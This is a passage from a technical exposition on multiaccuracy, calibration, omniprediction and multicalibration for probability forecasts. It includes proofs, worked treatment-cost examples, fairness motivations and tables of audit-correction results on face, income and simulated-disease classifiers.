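The number 1/2 comes from a midpoint. If the yes/no outcomes and a yes/no forecast are written as two long strings, the distance between them is the fraction of places where they differ. This distance is 1/2 when the forecast is uncorrelated with the outcomes. A benchmark rule halfway between them differs from each in a quarter of places, so its correlation with each is 1/2. This satisfies multiaccuracy, which requires only that the rule correlate equally with the forecast and the outcomes. The midpoint by itself rules out taking the forecast at face value. To rule out every relabelling, Casacuberta and colleagues also had to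 make the outcome equally likely to be yes or no on each level set.

The failure is not peculiar to majority votes. Suppose there is a function $g(x)$, with values ±1, that looks like a coin toss to every test in $\mathcal{C}$. Cryptographers call such functions pseudorandom, and under standard assumptions they exist for any class of tests that run efficiently. Take a benchmark rule $f$ that answers yes for half the population, and set

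$$p^*=\frac{2+f+g}{4},\qquad p=\frac{2+f-g}{4}.$$

The true probability differs from $p$ by $g/2$, which none of the tests can detect. Where $p$ is 1, $f$ is +1 and $g$ is −1, so the true probability is 1/2. It is also 1/2 where $p$ is 0. Where $p$ is 1/2, the true probability is 0 for about half the cases and 1 for the others. The outcome is again 1 very nearly half the time on every level set of $p$, while $f$ has a correlation of about 1/2 with the outcome. So the problem can arise even with very rich classes of tests, as long as there is some pattern they can't detect.

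### What a very good benchmark rule guarantees

The same geometry gives a positive result when some rule in $\mathcal{C}$ has correlation $\rho > 1/2$ with the outcome. The rule then differs from the outcomes in a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of cases, and by multiaccuracy it differs from the forecast in the same fraction. By the triangle inequality, the forecast and the outcomes differ in at most $1-\rho$ of cases, so their correlation is at least $2\rho-1$, and the forecast makes at most twice as many mistakes as the rule. If the rule is right for 90 percent of patients, the forecast is right for at least 80 percent, but a rule that is right for 75 percent guarantees only 50 percent, which is no better than a coin flip.

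Casacuberta and colleagues extend this to forecasts with any values between 0 and 1, using the identity

$$2p^*-1=\big[p^*p-(1-p^*)(1-p)\big]+(p^*-p).$$

Multiplying both sides by the rule $r(x)$ and averaging over the population turns the left side into $\rho$. The last term is at most the tolerance $\alpha$, because $r$ is one of the tests. The bracket contributes at most $A=\mathbb{E}[p^*p+(1-p^*)(1-p)]$, the probability that a real outcome agrees with a simulated one drawn with probability $p(x)$. So $\rho\le A+\alpha$. The correlation of $2p-1$ with the outcome equals $2A-1$, so it is at least $2\rho-1-2\alpha$.

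Kim and colleagues had proved a related bound for single groups, assuming that the features determine the outcome. The bound applies to a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population when some test is, on average, within $\tau$ of the correct ±1 answers inside the group and of 0 outside it. Rounding the forecast to yes or no then gives an error rate in the group of at most $2(\alpha+\tau)/\gamma$. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, a tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.005 and a test that is wrong for 2.5 percent of the group, the bound is 20 percent. The bound gives a group some protection, but only if a simple test could already have predicted its outcomes well.

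A user who needs more can also ask for calibration, which removes the restriction to correlations above 1/2. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, November 2026) gives another way to avoid the restriction, for someone who can run the learning algorithm and not just read one finished forecast. In the paper's guiding example, $n$ people each toss a coin, the outcome is whether the last person's coin lands heads, and the tests depend only on the number of heads. Anyone else's toss is an exactly multiaccurate forecast, because the tests treat all the people alike, but it is independent of the outcome and has squared error 1/2. Averaging $t$ such forecasts reduces the error to $\tfrac14(1+1/t)$, which approaches the 1/4 of always forecasting 50 percent as $t$ grows, but the average is still independent of the outcome.

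To get further, they alter the outcomes in the data between calls, so that each new forecast must be multiaccurate within the level sets of a weighted average of the earlier ones. This requirement prevents the algorithm from returning uninformative forecasts indefinitely. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's average absolute error takes at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ calls. Because the method needs repeated calls to the learning algorithm, it doesn't help a hospital that has bought a single multiaccurate forecast and has no access to that algorithm.

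### Early experiments on correcting finished models

Worst cases like these require a forecast whose errors are exactly the kind the tests can't detect. Kim and colleagues started with models that already predicted fairly well and asked whether correcting them for multiaccuracy would reduce errors in badly served groups. Their method repeatedly audits the residuals with a simple model, called the auditor, and adjusts the predictions based on the result. It needs the original model's outputs and a modest set of labelled cases, but no access to the model's internals.

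In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to classify faces as male or female. They trained it on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, on which it was 98.4 percent accurate, and tested it on two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. PPB is much more evenly balanced by gender and skin colour. The auditor was a linear regression on a compressed encoding of each image, without labels for race or gender.

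Two further experiments used decision trees as auditors. In the first, the task was to predict whether a person in American census data earned more than $50,000, and the audit used 3,017 people. In the second, the task was to predict a simulated disease from 60 real features of UK Biobank participants. The disease depended on those features differently in each of four groups, and the audit used 4,000 people. The auditors again had no access to the attributes that defined the groups. The table shows the percentage of wrong classifications before and after correction.

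| Task | Everyone | Group with most errors at first | Group with fewest errors at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, LFW+a | 5.4 → 4.1 | Non-Black women: 23.4 → 11.7 | Non-Black men: 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Faces, PPB | 9.9 → 3.9 | Dark-skinned women: 39.8 → 12.5 | Light-skinned men: 0.0 → 0.8 |
| Income | 19.3 → 14.7 | White men: 24.9 → 18.3 | Black women: 4.8 → 4.5 |
| Invented disease | 18.9 → 16.0 | Older women: 36.8 → 26.5 | Older men: 10.9 → 9.0 |

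Results improved in all four cases, both for the worst-served group and for the population as a whole. On PPB, the audit used only 855 faces. Its first round found that the model mainly got women wrong, and its second picked out dark-skinned women, so the audit also helped diagnose the fault. However, the test set had only 415 faces, and fewer than 90 were of dark-skinned women.

On LFW+a, the correction raised the error rate for non-Black men fivefold. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" theorem for groups that the auditor tests, but the theorem allows a group's error rate to triple and then rise by a further margin.

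Retraining the last two layers of the face network on the same audit data did somewhat better overall than correction, with errors of 3.8 percent on LFW+a and 2.2 percent on PPB, but correction did better when audit data were very scarce. For income and disease, correction was compared only with separate models for each group, trained on the small audit sets alone, which is a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may come from poorly trained initial models.

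All these figures count false positives and false negatives equally, which corresponds to a treatment threshold of one half. A user with a threshold of 0.1 can't tell from these figures whether the corrected predictions would lead to better decisions.

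## How calibration and multiaccuracy together serve many losses

If a forecast is both calibrated and multiaccurate, anyone who acts as if its probabilities were correct will do about as well, under their own loss, as the best *benchmark rule*, a simple rule from features to actions such as treating everyone over 60. This holds at every treatment threshold, and the forecaster does not need to know the loss. Gopalan and colleagues prove this by comparing the real outcomes with imaginary ones drawn at random from the forecast. Their proof also shows which tests each kind of loss requires.

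### Omnipredictors

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a family of losses and $\mathcal{C}$ a class of benchmark rules $c(x)$. A predictor $p$ is an *omnipredictor* with error $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,c(x))\big]+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } \ell\in\mathcal{L} \text{ and } c\in\mathcal{C}.$$

The left side is the average loss of a user who chooses the best response to each forecast, and the right side is the average loss of the benchmark rule. The predictor stays the same for every loss, though the best rule may differ. In machine learning, someone usually picks a loss, trains a model to minimise it, and has to train again when the loss changes. Gopalan, Kalai and three co-authors introduced omniprediction in 2022 as a way to train only once.

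The true probability $p^*$ is an omnipredictor for every family of losses and every class of rules. For other predictors, the strength of the guarantee depends on $\mathcal{C}$, and richer classes are harder to match. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only blanket policies, predicting the base rate for everyone is enough, because the best response to that forecast is the best blanket policy.

### The proof

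A *simulated outcome* $\tilde y$ is an outcome drawn at random with probability $p(x)$, as if the predictor were right. A patient with a forecast of 0.3 has a simulated heart attack with probability 0.3, whatever their true risk. On simulated outcomes, $p$ is the true probability by construction. Best responses therefore minimise the expected loss for each patient separately, and no rule can do better:

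$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde y,k_\ell(p(x)))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde y,c(x))\big]\quad\text{for every loss and every rule.}$$

This inequality holds even for a terrible forecast, so it is worth something only if the average losses hardly change when real outcomes replace simulated ones. To see how much they change, write $\partial\ell(a)=\ell(1,a)-\ell(0,a)$ for the extra loss from action $a$ when the outcome is yes rather than no. Because $y$ is either 0 or 1,

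$$\ell(y,a)=\ell(0,a)+y\,\partial\ell(a).$$

Now let $a(x)$ be the action that some rule picks for a patient with features $x$. Among patients with the same features, simulated outcomes average $p(x)$. The term $\ell(0,a)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,a(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde y,a(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\partial\ell(a(x))\,(y-p(x))\big].$$

The average loss thus changes by the average product of the residual and a test, where the test is $\partial\ell$ of the action the rule picks.

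When the actions are best responses, the test is $\partial\ell(k_\ell(p(x)))$. This is a calibration test because it depends only on the prediction. If the outcome changes the loss of any action by at most 1, the test has values between −1 and 1, and the average loss changes by at most the ECE, which we call $\alpha_1$. Gopalan and colleagues call this property *decision OI*, where OI stands for outcome indistinguishability.

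When the actions come from a benchmark rule, the test is

$$\partial\ell(c(x))=\ell(1,c(x))-\ell(0,c(x)),$$

which depends on the features alone. If the predictor is multiaccurate for all these functions with tolerance $\alpha_2$, the rule's average loss changes by at most $\alpha_2$. This property is *hypothesis OI*. Going from real outcomes to simulated ones and back then gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))\big]&\le\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde y,k_\ell(p(x)))\big]+\alpha_1\\&\le\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde y,c(x))\big]+\alpha_1\\&\le\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,c(x))\big]+\alpha_1+\alpha_2,\end{aligned}$$

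so $p$ is an omnipredictor with error $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$.

The same two bounds imply a stronger property than omniprediction, which guarantees only that a user will not lose much by using the forecast instead of a benchmark rule. The *loss advantage* of best responses over a benchmark rule is the rule's average loss minus that of the best responses. *Loss OI* with error $\varepsilon$ means that this advantage differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between real and simulated outcomes, for every loss in the family and every rule in the class. Here $\varepsilon=\alpha_1+\alpha_2$. A user can calculate the simulated advantage from the forecasts alone, before any outcomes are known, and under loss OI it is roughly what they will gain by using the forecast instead of the rule.

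The idea of comparing real with simulated outcomes comes from a 2021 paper by Dwork, Kim and others, who asked when a given set of algorithms can't tell the two apart. If the algorithms may combine features and predictions freely, passing all their tests amounts to multicalibration. The loss advantage is a difference of two terms. One involves the features, through $c(x)$, and the other involves the prediction, through the best response. Because neither term combines features and predictions, calibration over the whole population and multiaccuracy are enough.

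Later papers also use this method. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) note in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that the best known omniprediction algorithms for particular families of losses start from loss OI. They also prove a converse, which bears on which conditions are necessary. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) applies the method to outcomes with more than two classes.

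The proof uses only one calibration test for each loss, so a small ECE is a stronger condition than it needs. Gibbs and Tibshirani show in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) that achieving both a small ECE and multiaccuracy can require more data than omniprediction.

### The two errors in the treatment example

In the treatment problem, $\partial\ell$ is 0 for treating a patient and 1 for not treating, so only untreated patients can make the real and simulated losses differ. The difference is the share of patients who go untreated times the gap between their actual illness rate and their average forecast.

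The table applies this to three forecasts for the four-type population. The last two columns give the size of the change in average loss when real outcomes replace simulated ones, for the best responses and for the benchmark rule.

| Forecast and cost | Benchmark rule | Simulated advantage | Real advantage | Change for best responses | Change for benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 for everyone, $c=0.4$ | Treat patients with the first feature | 0.0125 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.0625 |
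| Least squares, $c=0.25$ | Treat everyone | 0.0313 | −0.0625 | 0.0938 | 0 |
| The clinic's 0.2 or 0.5, $c=0.4$ | Treat patients without the second feature | 0.075 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The calibrated constant forecast correctly estimates the average loss of its own best response but not that of the benchmark rule, because the patients the rule leaves untreated fall ill at a rate of 1/4 rather than 3/8. The rule therefore looks slightly worse than treating nobody on simulated outcomes, although it is better on real ones.

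The multiaccurate least-squares forecast, by contrast, gives the right loss for treating everyone but greatly underestimates the loss of its own best response, which leaves type 01 untreated.

The clinic's forecast is neither calibrated nor multiaccurate. A manager who trusted it would expect to save 0.075 per patient compared with treating everyone who lacks the second feature, but would actually save nothing. The two errors, 0.025 and 0.05, are in the same direction here, so the expected saving is off by their sum, which is the most the proof allows.

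### Which tests each family of losses needs

The calibration half of the proof is the same for every *bounded* loss, meaning one with $|\partial\ell|\le1$. The multiaccuracy half requires the functions $\partial\ell(c(x))$ as tests, and these depend on the loss. For some losses they are the rules in $\mathcal{C}$, up to a constant or a change of sign, while for others they form a much larger class. The table assumes an ECE of at most $\alpha$, and $t$ denotes a numerical action.

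| Losses | Benchmark rules | Tests for multiaccuracy | Tolerance | Error of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(t)-yt$, including squared and logistic loss | Weighted sums of functions in $\mathcal{C}$, with absolute weights adding up to at most $B$ | $c(x)$ | $\alpha/B$ | $2\alpha$ if best responses lie between −1 and 1 |
| Any bounded loss | Yes/no rules | $c(x)$ | $\alpha$ | $4\alpha$ |
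| $\lvert y-t\rvert^p$ | Rules with values from 0 to 1 | Powers of $c(x)$, up to $p-1$ for even $p$ and $p$ for odd $p$ | About $\alpha/2^p$ | $2\alpha$ |
| Bounded Lipschitz losses | Rules with values from −1 to 1 | Whether $c(x)$ lies in a given interval of width $\alpha$ | $\alpha^2$ | $4\alpha$ |
| Any bounded loss | Any rules | All functions of $c(x)$ with values from −1 to 1 | $\alpha$ | $2\alpha$ |

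**Losses of the form $g(t)-yt$.** Statisticians use these losses to fit generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The function $g$ is convex, and its slope takes every value between 0 and 1. The calculation takes one line:

$$\partial\ell(t)=\big(g(t)-t\big)-g(t)=-t.$$

The test for a rule $c(x)$ is therefore $-c(x)$, and multiaccuracy for $\mathcal{C}$ itself is enough. With $g(t)=t^2/2$, the loss equals $\tfrac12(y-t)^2-\tfrac12y^2$. Since $\tfrac12y^2$ doesn't depend on the action, this loss ranks actions as squared error does. With $g(t)=\log(1+e^t)$, the loss is the logistic loss.

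The rules can also be weighted sums $h(x)=\sum_j w_jc_j(x)$, as in a regression. If the absolute weights add up to at most $B$, the average product of $h$ and the residual is at most $B$ times the tolerance for $\mathcal{C}$. A calibrated and multiaccurate forecast therefore does about as well on squared error as the best linear regression, and about as well on logistic loss as the best logistic regression, provided the regressions' weights are not too large.

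For logistic loss, the expected loss $g(t)-pt$ is lowest at $t=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $g'(t)=p$. This best response is infinite when the forecast is 0 or 1, so a small ECE does not control the corresponding calibration test. Gopalan and colleagues therefore truncate the response to lie between $-D$ and $D$. With $D=4.6$, which treats every forecast above 0.99 as 0.99 and every forecast below 0.01 as 0.01, the truncation adds at most about 0.01 to the expected loss, but the calibration part of the error becomes $4.6$ times the ECE.

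For squared error, loss OI is equivalent to a statement in geometry. The advantage of $p$ over a rule $h$ is $\mathbb{E}[(p^*-h)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p)^2]$ on real outcomes, because the randomness of the outcomes cancels, and $\mathbb{E}[(p-h)^2]$ on simulated ones. If the two are equal, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-h)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(p-h)^2\big].$$

This is Pythagoras's theorem for a triangle with corners $p^*$, $p$ and $h$ and a right angle at $p$. For the calibrated first-feature forecast and the constant rule 3/8, the three terms are 0.1719, 0.1563 and 0.0156. So the rule closest to $p$ is also closest to the unknown $p^*$. Gopalan and colleagues prove the same equivalence for other strictly convex $g$, with a different measure of distance for each.

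**Yes/no rules.** Suppose that a benchmark rule only ever takes two actions, coded as 0 and 1. A straight line passes through any two points, so

$$\partial\ell(c(x))=\partial\ell(0)+c(x)\,\big[\partial\ell(1)-\partial\ell(0)\big].$$

For a bounded loss, the constant is at most 1 in size and the slope is at most 2. If $\mathcal{C}$ includes the constant test, multiaccuracy with tolerance $\alpha$ keeps the average product with the residual below $3\alpha$, and calibration adds another $\alpha$ to the bound. The loss need not be convex or continuous. It can count mistakes, or weigh missed illnesses more heavily than unnecessary treatments in any proportion. Only the benchmark is limited to two actions. The user may choose among more, such as no drug, a low dose or a high dose.

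**Powers of the error.** For the loss $|y-t|^p$ with $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\partial\ell(t)=(1-t)^p-t^p.$$

This is a polynomial in $t$, so the tests are powers of $c(x)$. For absolute error ($p=1$) and squared error ($p=2$) it equals $1-2t$, and $\mathcal{C}$ with the constant test is enough. For $p=4$ it is $1-4t+6t^2-4t^3$, so the tests must also include the squares and cubes of $c(x)$.

Without the cubes, loss OI can fail. Suppose that each of three features is present independently with probability 1/2, and a patient falls ill exactly when an odd number of them is present. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone is calibrated. Let the benchmark rule $c(x)$ report the fraction of the three features present. The residual is uncorrelated with $c(x)$ and with its square, but its average product with the cube is 1/72. Under the loss $(y-t)^4$, the rule's average loss is therefore 0.148 on real outcomes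 and 0.204 on simulated ones, so loss OI fails.

The forecast is still better than the rule, because the best response to it, 1/2, has a loss of only 0.0625. Gopalan and colleagues use this example, on a different scale, to prove that loss OI is strictly stronger than omniprediction.

**Lipschitz losses.** A loss is Lipschitz if a small change in the action makes only a proportionately small change in the loss. We can then round the benchmark rule's values without changing $\partial\ell(c(x))$ much. We divide the range from −1 to 1 into $2/\alpha$ intervals of width $\alpha$, and replace $\partial\ell(c(x))$ with its value at the midpoint of the interval that contains $c(x)$. This changes the test by at most $\alpha/2$. The rounded test is a sum of interval indicators with weights between −1 and 1. If each indicator's average product with the residual is at most $\alpha^2$, together they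 contribute at most $(2/\alpha)\,\alpha^2=2\alpha$.

Such losses need not be convex, but the tests are demanding. With $\alpha=0.05$, every benchmark rule has 40 intervals, each with a tolerance of 0.0025. If the losses are also convex, multicalibration for $\mathcal{C}$ itself gives omniprediction without the interval tests.

**Arbitrary bounded losses.** When nothing more is known about the loss, $\partial\ell(c(x))$ could be any function of $c(x)$ with values between −1 and 1, so the forecaster has to test all of them. The added difficulty depends on the class. If $\mathcal{C}$ consists of weighted sums of features, the functions of $c(x)$ include every rule that checks whether a weighted sum exceeds some threshold. Finding such a rule that correlates with the residual can take far more computation than finding a weighted sum that does. If $\mathcal{C}$ consists of decision trees, the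 test is no harder. A tree sorts patients into leaves and gives each leaf a value, so applying a function to the output changes only those values and produces another tree of the same size, which is already in the class.

### A more direct proof for yes/no decisions

Casacuberta and colleagues, whose majority-vote example showed how little multiaccuracy alone can guarantee, give another proof for yes/no decisions, which separates the roles of the two conditions more clearly. As before, the correlation of a yes/no rule with the outcome is the share of cases it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The user answers yes when $p(x)>1/2$ and no otherwise.

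Calibration makes any departure from 1/2 useful. In a level set with prediction $v$ above 1/2 and outcome frequency $f(v)$, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones is

$$2f(v)-1=(2v-1)+2\,(f(v)-v)\;\ge\;|2v-1|-2\,|f(v)-v|.$$

The same bound holds below 1/2, where the user answers no. Averaging over the population shows that the user's correlation with the outcome is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\,|2p(x)-1|-2\alpha_1,$$

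where $\alpha_1$ is again the ECE. A calibrated forecast can therefore be useless for this decision only if it stays close to 1/2 for nearly everyone.

Multiaccuracy rules that out whenever some benchmark rule is informative. Let $r(x)$ be a rule in $\mathcal{C}$ with values ±1 and correlation $\rho=\mathbb{E}[r(x)(2y-1)]$. By multiaccuracy, replacing $y$ with $p(x)$ changes this average by at most $2\alpha_2$. Since $r(x)$ is never larger than 1 in size,

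$$\mathbb{E}\,|2p(x)-1|\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)(2p(x)-1)\big]\;\ge\;\rho-2\alpha_2.$$

Together, the two bounds guarantee the user a correlation of at least $\rho-2\alpha_1-2\alpha_2$. A benchmark rule that is right for 75 percent of patients has $\rho=1/2$. Multiaccuracy alone guaranteed nothing better than a coin toss here, but adding calibration guarantees that the forecast is also right for about 75 percent of patients.

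The majority-vote population shows why a forecaster needs both conditions. Recalibrating the misleading multiaccurate forecast would change it to 1/2 for everyone, which is no longer multiaccurate because patients with the first symptom fall ill at a rate of 3/4. One forecast that meets both conditions assigns 1 to patients with both of the first two symptoms, 1/2 to those with exactly one, and 0 to those with neither. Rounding it gives the right answer for 75 percent of patients, which matches the best rule in the class.

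Nothing in the argument is special to one half. Let $r(x)$ be +1 for patients whom a rule treats and −1 for the rest. The rule's average loss at treatment cost $c$ is then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\,y+c\,]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)(y-c)\big].$$

Calibration implies that the threshold rule makes the last average at least $\mathbb{E}|p(x)-c|-\alpha_1$, and multiaccuracy implies that no benchmark rule makes it more than $\mathbb{E}|p(x)-c|+\alpha_2$. The threshold rule's loss is therefore at most $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/2$ above that of the best benchmark rule, whatever the cost of treatment. If both errors are 0.005 and the harm costs 100,000 dollars, the excess loss is at most 500 dollars per patient on average. That would be small for a choice about surgery but far too large for a choice about a ten-dollar test.

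### The true risks of the four types

In the four-type population, exact calibration and exact multiaccuracy together leave only one possible forecast. Multiaccuracy alone leaves one free number, called $t$ above. If we write $q=\tfrac38-t$ for the prediction for type 00, the multiaccurate forecasts for types 00, 01, 10 and 11 are

$$q,\qquad \tfrac12-q,\qquad 1-q,\qquad q,$$

with $q$ between 0 and 1/2.

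Calibration then depends on which types share a prediction. Types 00 and 11 always do.

- If type 01 joins them, $q=\tfrac12-q$, so $q=1/4$. But only 1/6 of the patients in these three types fall ill, so the forecast is not calibrated.
- If type 10 joins them, $q=1-q$, so $q=1/2$. Only 1/3 of these patients fall ill, so calibration fails again.
- Otherwise types 00 and 11 form a level set of their own. None of them falls ill, so calibration requires $q=0$.

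The forecast is therefore 0, 1/2, 1 and 0, which are the true risks. Acting on it gives the lowest possible loss at every treatment cost, even though each test used only one feature.

The argument also works when calibration is only approximate. The ECE of these forecasts and their average distance from the true risks both equal $q$, except at $q=1/4$ and $q=1/2$, where the ECE is 1/8 and 1/4 respectively. So if a forecast is exactly multiaccurate and has an ECE of 0.02, its predictions are on average 0.02 away from the true risks.

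This result is specific to the example, where multiaccuracy left only one number undetermined and calibration happened to determine it. With ten yes/no features there are 1,024 types of patient, but the single-feature groups impose only 11 independent constraints, and calibration usually can't determine the rest. In the population where illness depends on whether an odd number of three features is present, a forecast of 1/2 for everyone is exactly calibrated and is multiaccurate for every single-feature group, even though every patient's true risk is 0 or 1. The forecast is as good as any rule that uses one feature, since half the patients fall ill whether or not a given feature is present, but a doctor who knew the pattern would make no mistakes.

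## Multicalibration: calibration inside every group

A forecast can be calibrated over the whole population and right on average in every group, and still be too low for some members of a group and too high for others. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration inside each group. Among the members of a group who receive a prediction of 30 percent, for example, the outcome should occur 30 percent of the time.

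### Tests that use features and predictions together

Multicalibration uses the products of calibration tests $h(p(x))$ and multiaccuracy tests $c(x)$. A predictor is multicalibrated for a class $\mathcal{C}$ with tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,h(p(x))\,(y-p(x))\big]\,\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C} \text{ and every } h \text{ with values between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

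Both earlier conditions are special cases. Setting $h=1$ gives multiaccuracy, and setting $c=1$ gives calibration, provided $\mathcal{C}$ contains the constant test. As with the ECE, we can write down the worst $h$, which on each level set takes the sign of the average of $c(x)(y-p(x))$. The condition then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(y-p(x))\mid p(x)\big]\Big|\le\alpha,$$

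which is the form that Gopalan and colleagues use. If $c$ marks a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population, the left side is $\gamma$ times the ECE within the group. The group's own ECE is therefore at most $\alpha/\gamma$.

The condition limits an average over level sets, so it allows large errors in small level sets. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues likewise exempt a small fraction of each group in their definition. If a group of 1,000 people is spread over 100 predicted values, each value has about ten people, which is too few to check a probability.

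### The fairness motive

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worried about a lender who gives everyone in a poorer community the same low forecast. Such a lender can be perfectly calibrated within that community. Suppose a fifth of its members have steady jobs and repay 90 percent of the time, while the others repay 15 percent. The average is 30 percent, so a forecast of 0.3 for everyone is calibrated there, and a lender who acts on it will probably refuse them all. If the members with steady jobs are also a group in $\mathcal{C}$, the forecast is not multicalibrated, because it is 60 percentage points too low for them.

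A predictor can't be calibrated on every possible subgroup, for the same reason that it can't pass every test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then points to a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may just have been lucky. The researchers therefore require the predictor to be calibrated on every group that a chosen kind of computation could have picked out from the features in advance, such as every group that a small decision tree can define.

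Balance, a rival idea of fairness, compares people who had the same outcome. For example, it requires that borrowers who later repaid had the same average forecast in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object with an example of two cities. Over ten days, the forecast chance of rain is 80 percent every day in city A and 20 percent in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts were as good as anyone could ask, since nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny. But the forecast chance of rain was much higher on A's sunny days than on B's, which violates balance. The example is convincing where the difference in rates is real and the data record it correctly. It is less convincing where the outcomes themselves reflect past discrimination, a problem they set aside.

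They also prove that, as with multiaccuracy, a multicalibrated predictor of moderate size exists no matter how complicated the true risks are. Anyone who already has a predictor can make it multicalibrated without increasing its average squared distance from the true risks.

### Two groups with opposite errors

A small example shows how multicalibration differs from calibrated multiaccuracy. Groups G and H each make up half the population, and the predictor assigns 0.3 to half the members of each group and 0.7 to the other half.

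| | Forecast 0.3 | Forecast 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate in G | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| True rate in H | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| True rate overall | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The bottom row shows that the forecast is perfectly calibrated, and the last column shows that it is exactly multiaccurate for the two groups, since the average forecast in each is 0.5. The errors cancel along every row and every column, so neither kind of test detects them, but a product test can. One such test equals 1 for members of H with a forecast of 0.3 and 0 for everyone else. These people make up a quarter of the population and their forecast is 0.1 too low, so the average product of the test and the residual is 0.025.

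The next table gives the average loss when treatment costs $c=0.35$.

| Policy | Everyone | Within G | Within H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the forecast exceeds 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| Treat everyone | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Treat only G | 0.425 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Treat only H | 0.425 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Treat nobody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Treat if the true rate exceeds 0.35 | 0.3125 | 0.275 | 0.35 |

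Over the whole population, acting on the forecast does better than every rule based on group membership, as the theorem for calibrated multiaccuracy guarantees. Within H, however, acting on the forecast gives an average loss of 0.375 per person, compared with 0.35 for treating everyone, so a clinic that serves only H would do better to ignore the forecast and treat everyone. The forecast does worse in H because members with a forecast of 0.3 go untreated although their actual risk is above the threshold.

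This can't happen with an exactly multicalibrated forecast, because it is calibrated within H, and everything that calibration guarantees for a population then holds for H on its own. In particular, no rule based on the forecast, including treating everyone, can beat the best response in H. If the forecast is only approximately multicalibrated, the best response does worse than any such rule by at most the group's ECE, which is at most $\alpha/\gamma$.

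The true rates are a multicalibrated forecast, but so is a forecast of 0.5 for everyone, because half the members of each group fall ill. At $c=0.35$ the constant forecast leads to treating everyone, which removes the harm to H but raises the average loss over the whole population from 0.325 to 0.35. Multicalibration for a few large groups therefore doesn't make a forecast informative, so it is better to correct a good forecast than to accept an arbitrary multicalibrated one.

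### The theorem for convex losses

Multicalibration also helps users who have no interest in groups. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proved that a predictor multicalibrated for $\mathcal{C}$ is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that satisfy a mild limit on steepness. A loss is convex if, for each outcome, the loss of an average of several actions is no higher than the average of their losses. Squared error, absolute error and logistic loss are convex. The treatment loss is also convex if the action is the probability of treating, because the expected loss is then a straight line in that probability.

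Their opening example shows why one predictor for many losses is useful. Two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0.1 and 1, and the risk is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. Someone with treatment cost $c$ should treat when $(1-c)\,x_1>c\,x_2$. The boundary is the line $x_2=x_1$ at $c=1/2$ and $x_2=4x_1$ at $c=0.2$. If a model scores patients by a weighted sum of the features, its decision boundaries are all parallel, and recalibrating the scores can't change their slope. An omnipredictor for the class that contains just these two features comes close to the lowest possible loss at every treatment cost.

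**The proof.** Take exact multicalibration first, and look at the level set where the prediction is $v$, with $v$ strictly between 0 and 1. The outcome frequency there is $v$. Let $c(x)$ be a benchmark rule, and let $\mu$ be its average action on this level set. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be its average actions among those who fall ill and those who don't. Multicalibration says that $c(x)$ is uncorrelated with the outcome on the level set:

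$$0=\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(y-v)\mid p(x)=v\big]=v\,(\mu_1-\mu)=(1-v)\,(\mu-\mu_0).$$

So $\mu_1=\mu_0=\mu$: the rule takes the same average action for both kinds of patient. Its average loss on the level set then satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,c(x))\mid p(x)=v\big]&\ge v\,\ell(1,\mu_1)+(1-v)\,\ell(0,\mu_0)\\&=v\,\ell(1,\mu)+(1-v)\,\ell(0,\mu)\\&\ge v\,\ell(1,k_\ell(v))+(1-v)\,\ell(0,k_\ell(v)).\end{aligned}$$

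The first line uses convexity, separately for each outcome, to replace the varying actions with their average. The second uses the lack of correlation. The third holds because $k_\ell(v)$ is by definition the best single action when the risk is $v$. By calibration, the last expression is the actual average loss of someone who acts on the forecast. The bound is trivial for predictions of 0 and 1, so averaging over all level sets completes the proof.

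Suppose the outcome frequency on a level set is 0.4, and the rule assigns 0.2 to half the patients and 0.6 to the other half, with no relation to who falls ill. Its average squared error is 0.28. Assigning 0.4 to everyone reduces the error to 0.24 because it removes variation that was only noise.

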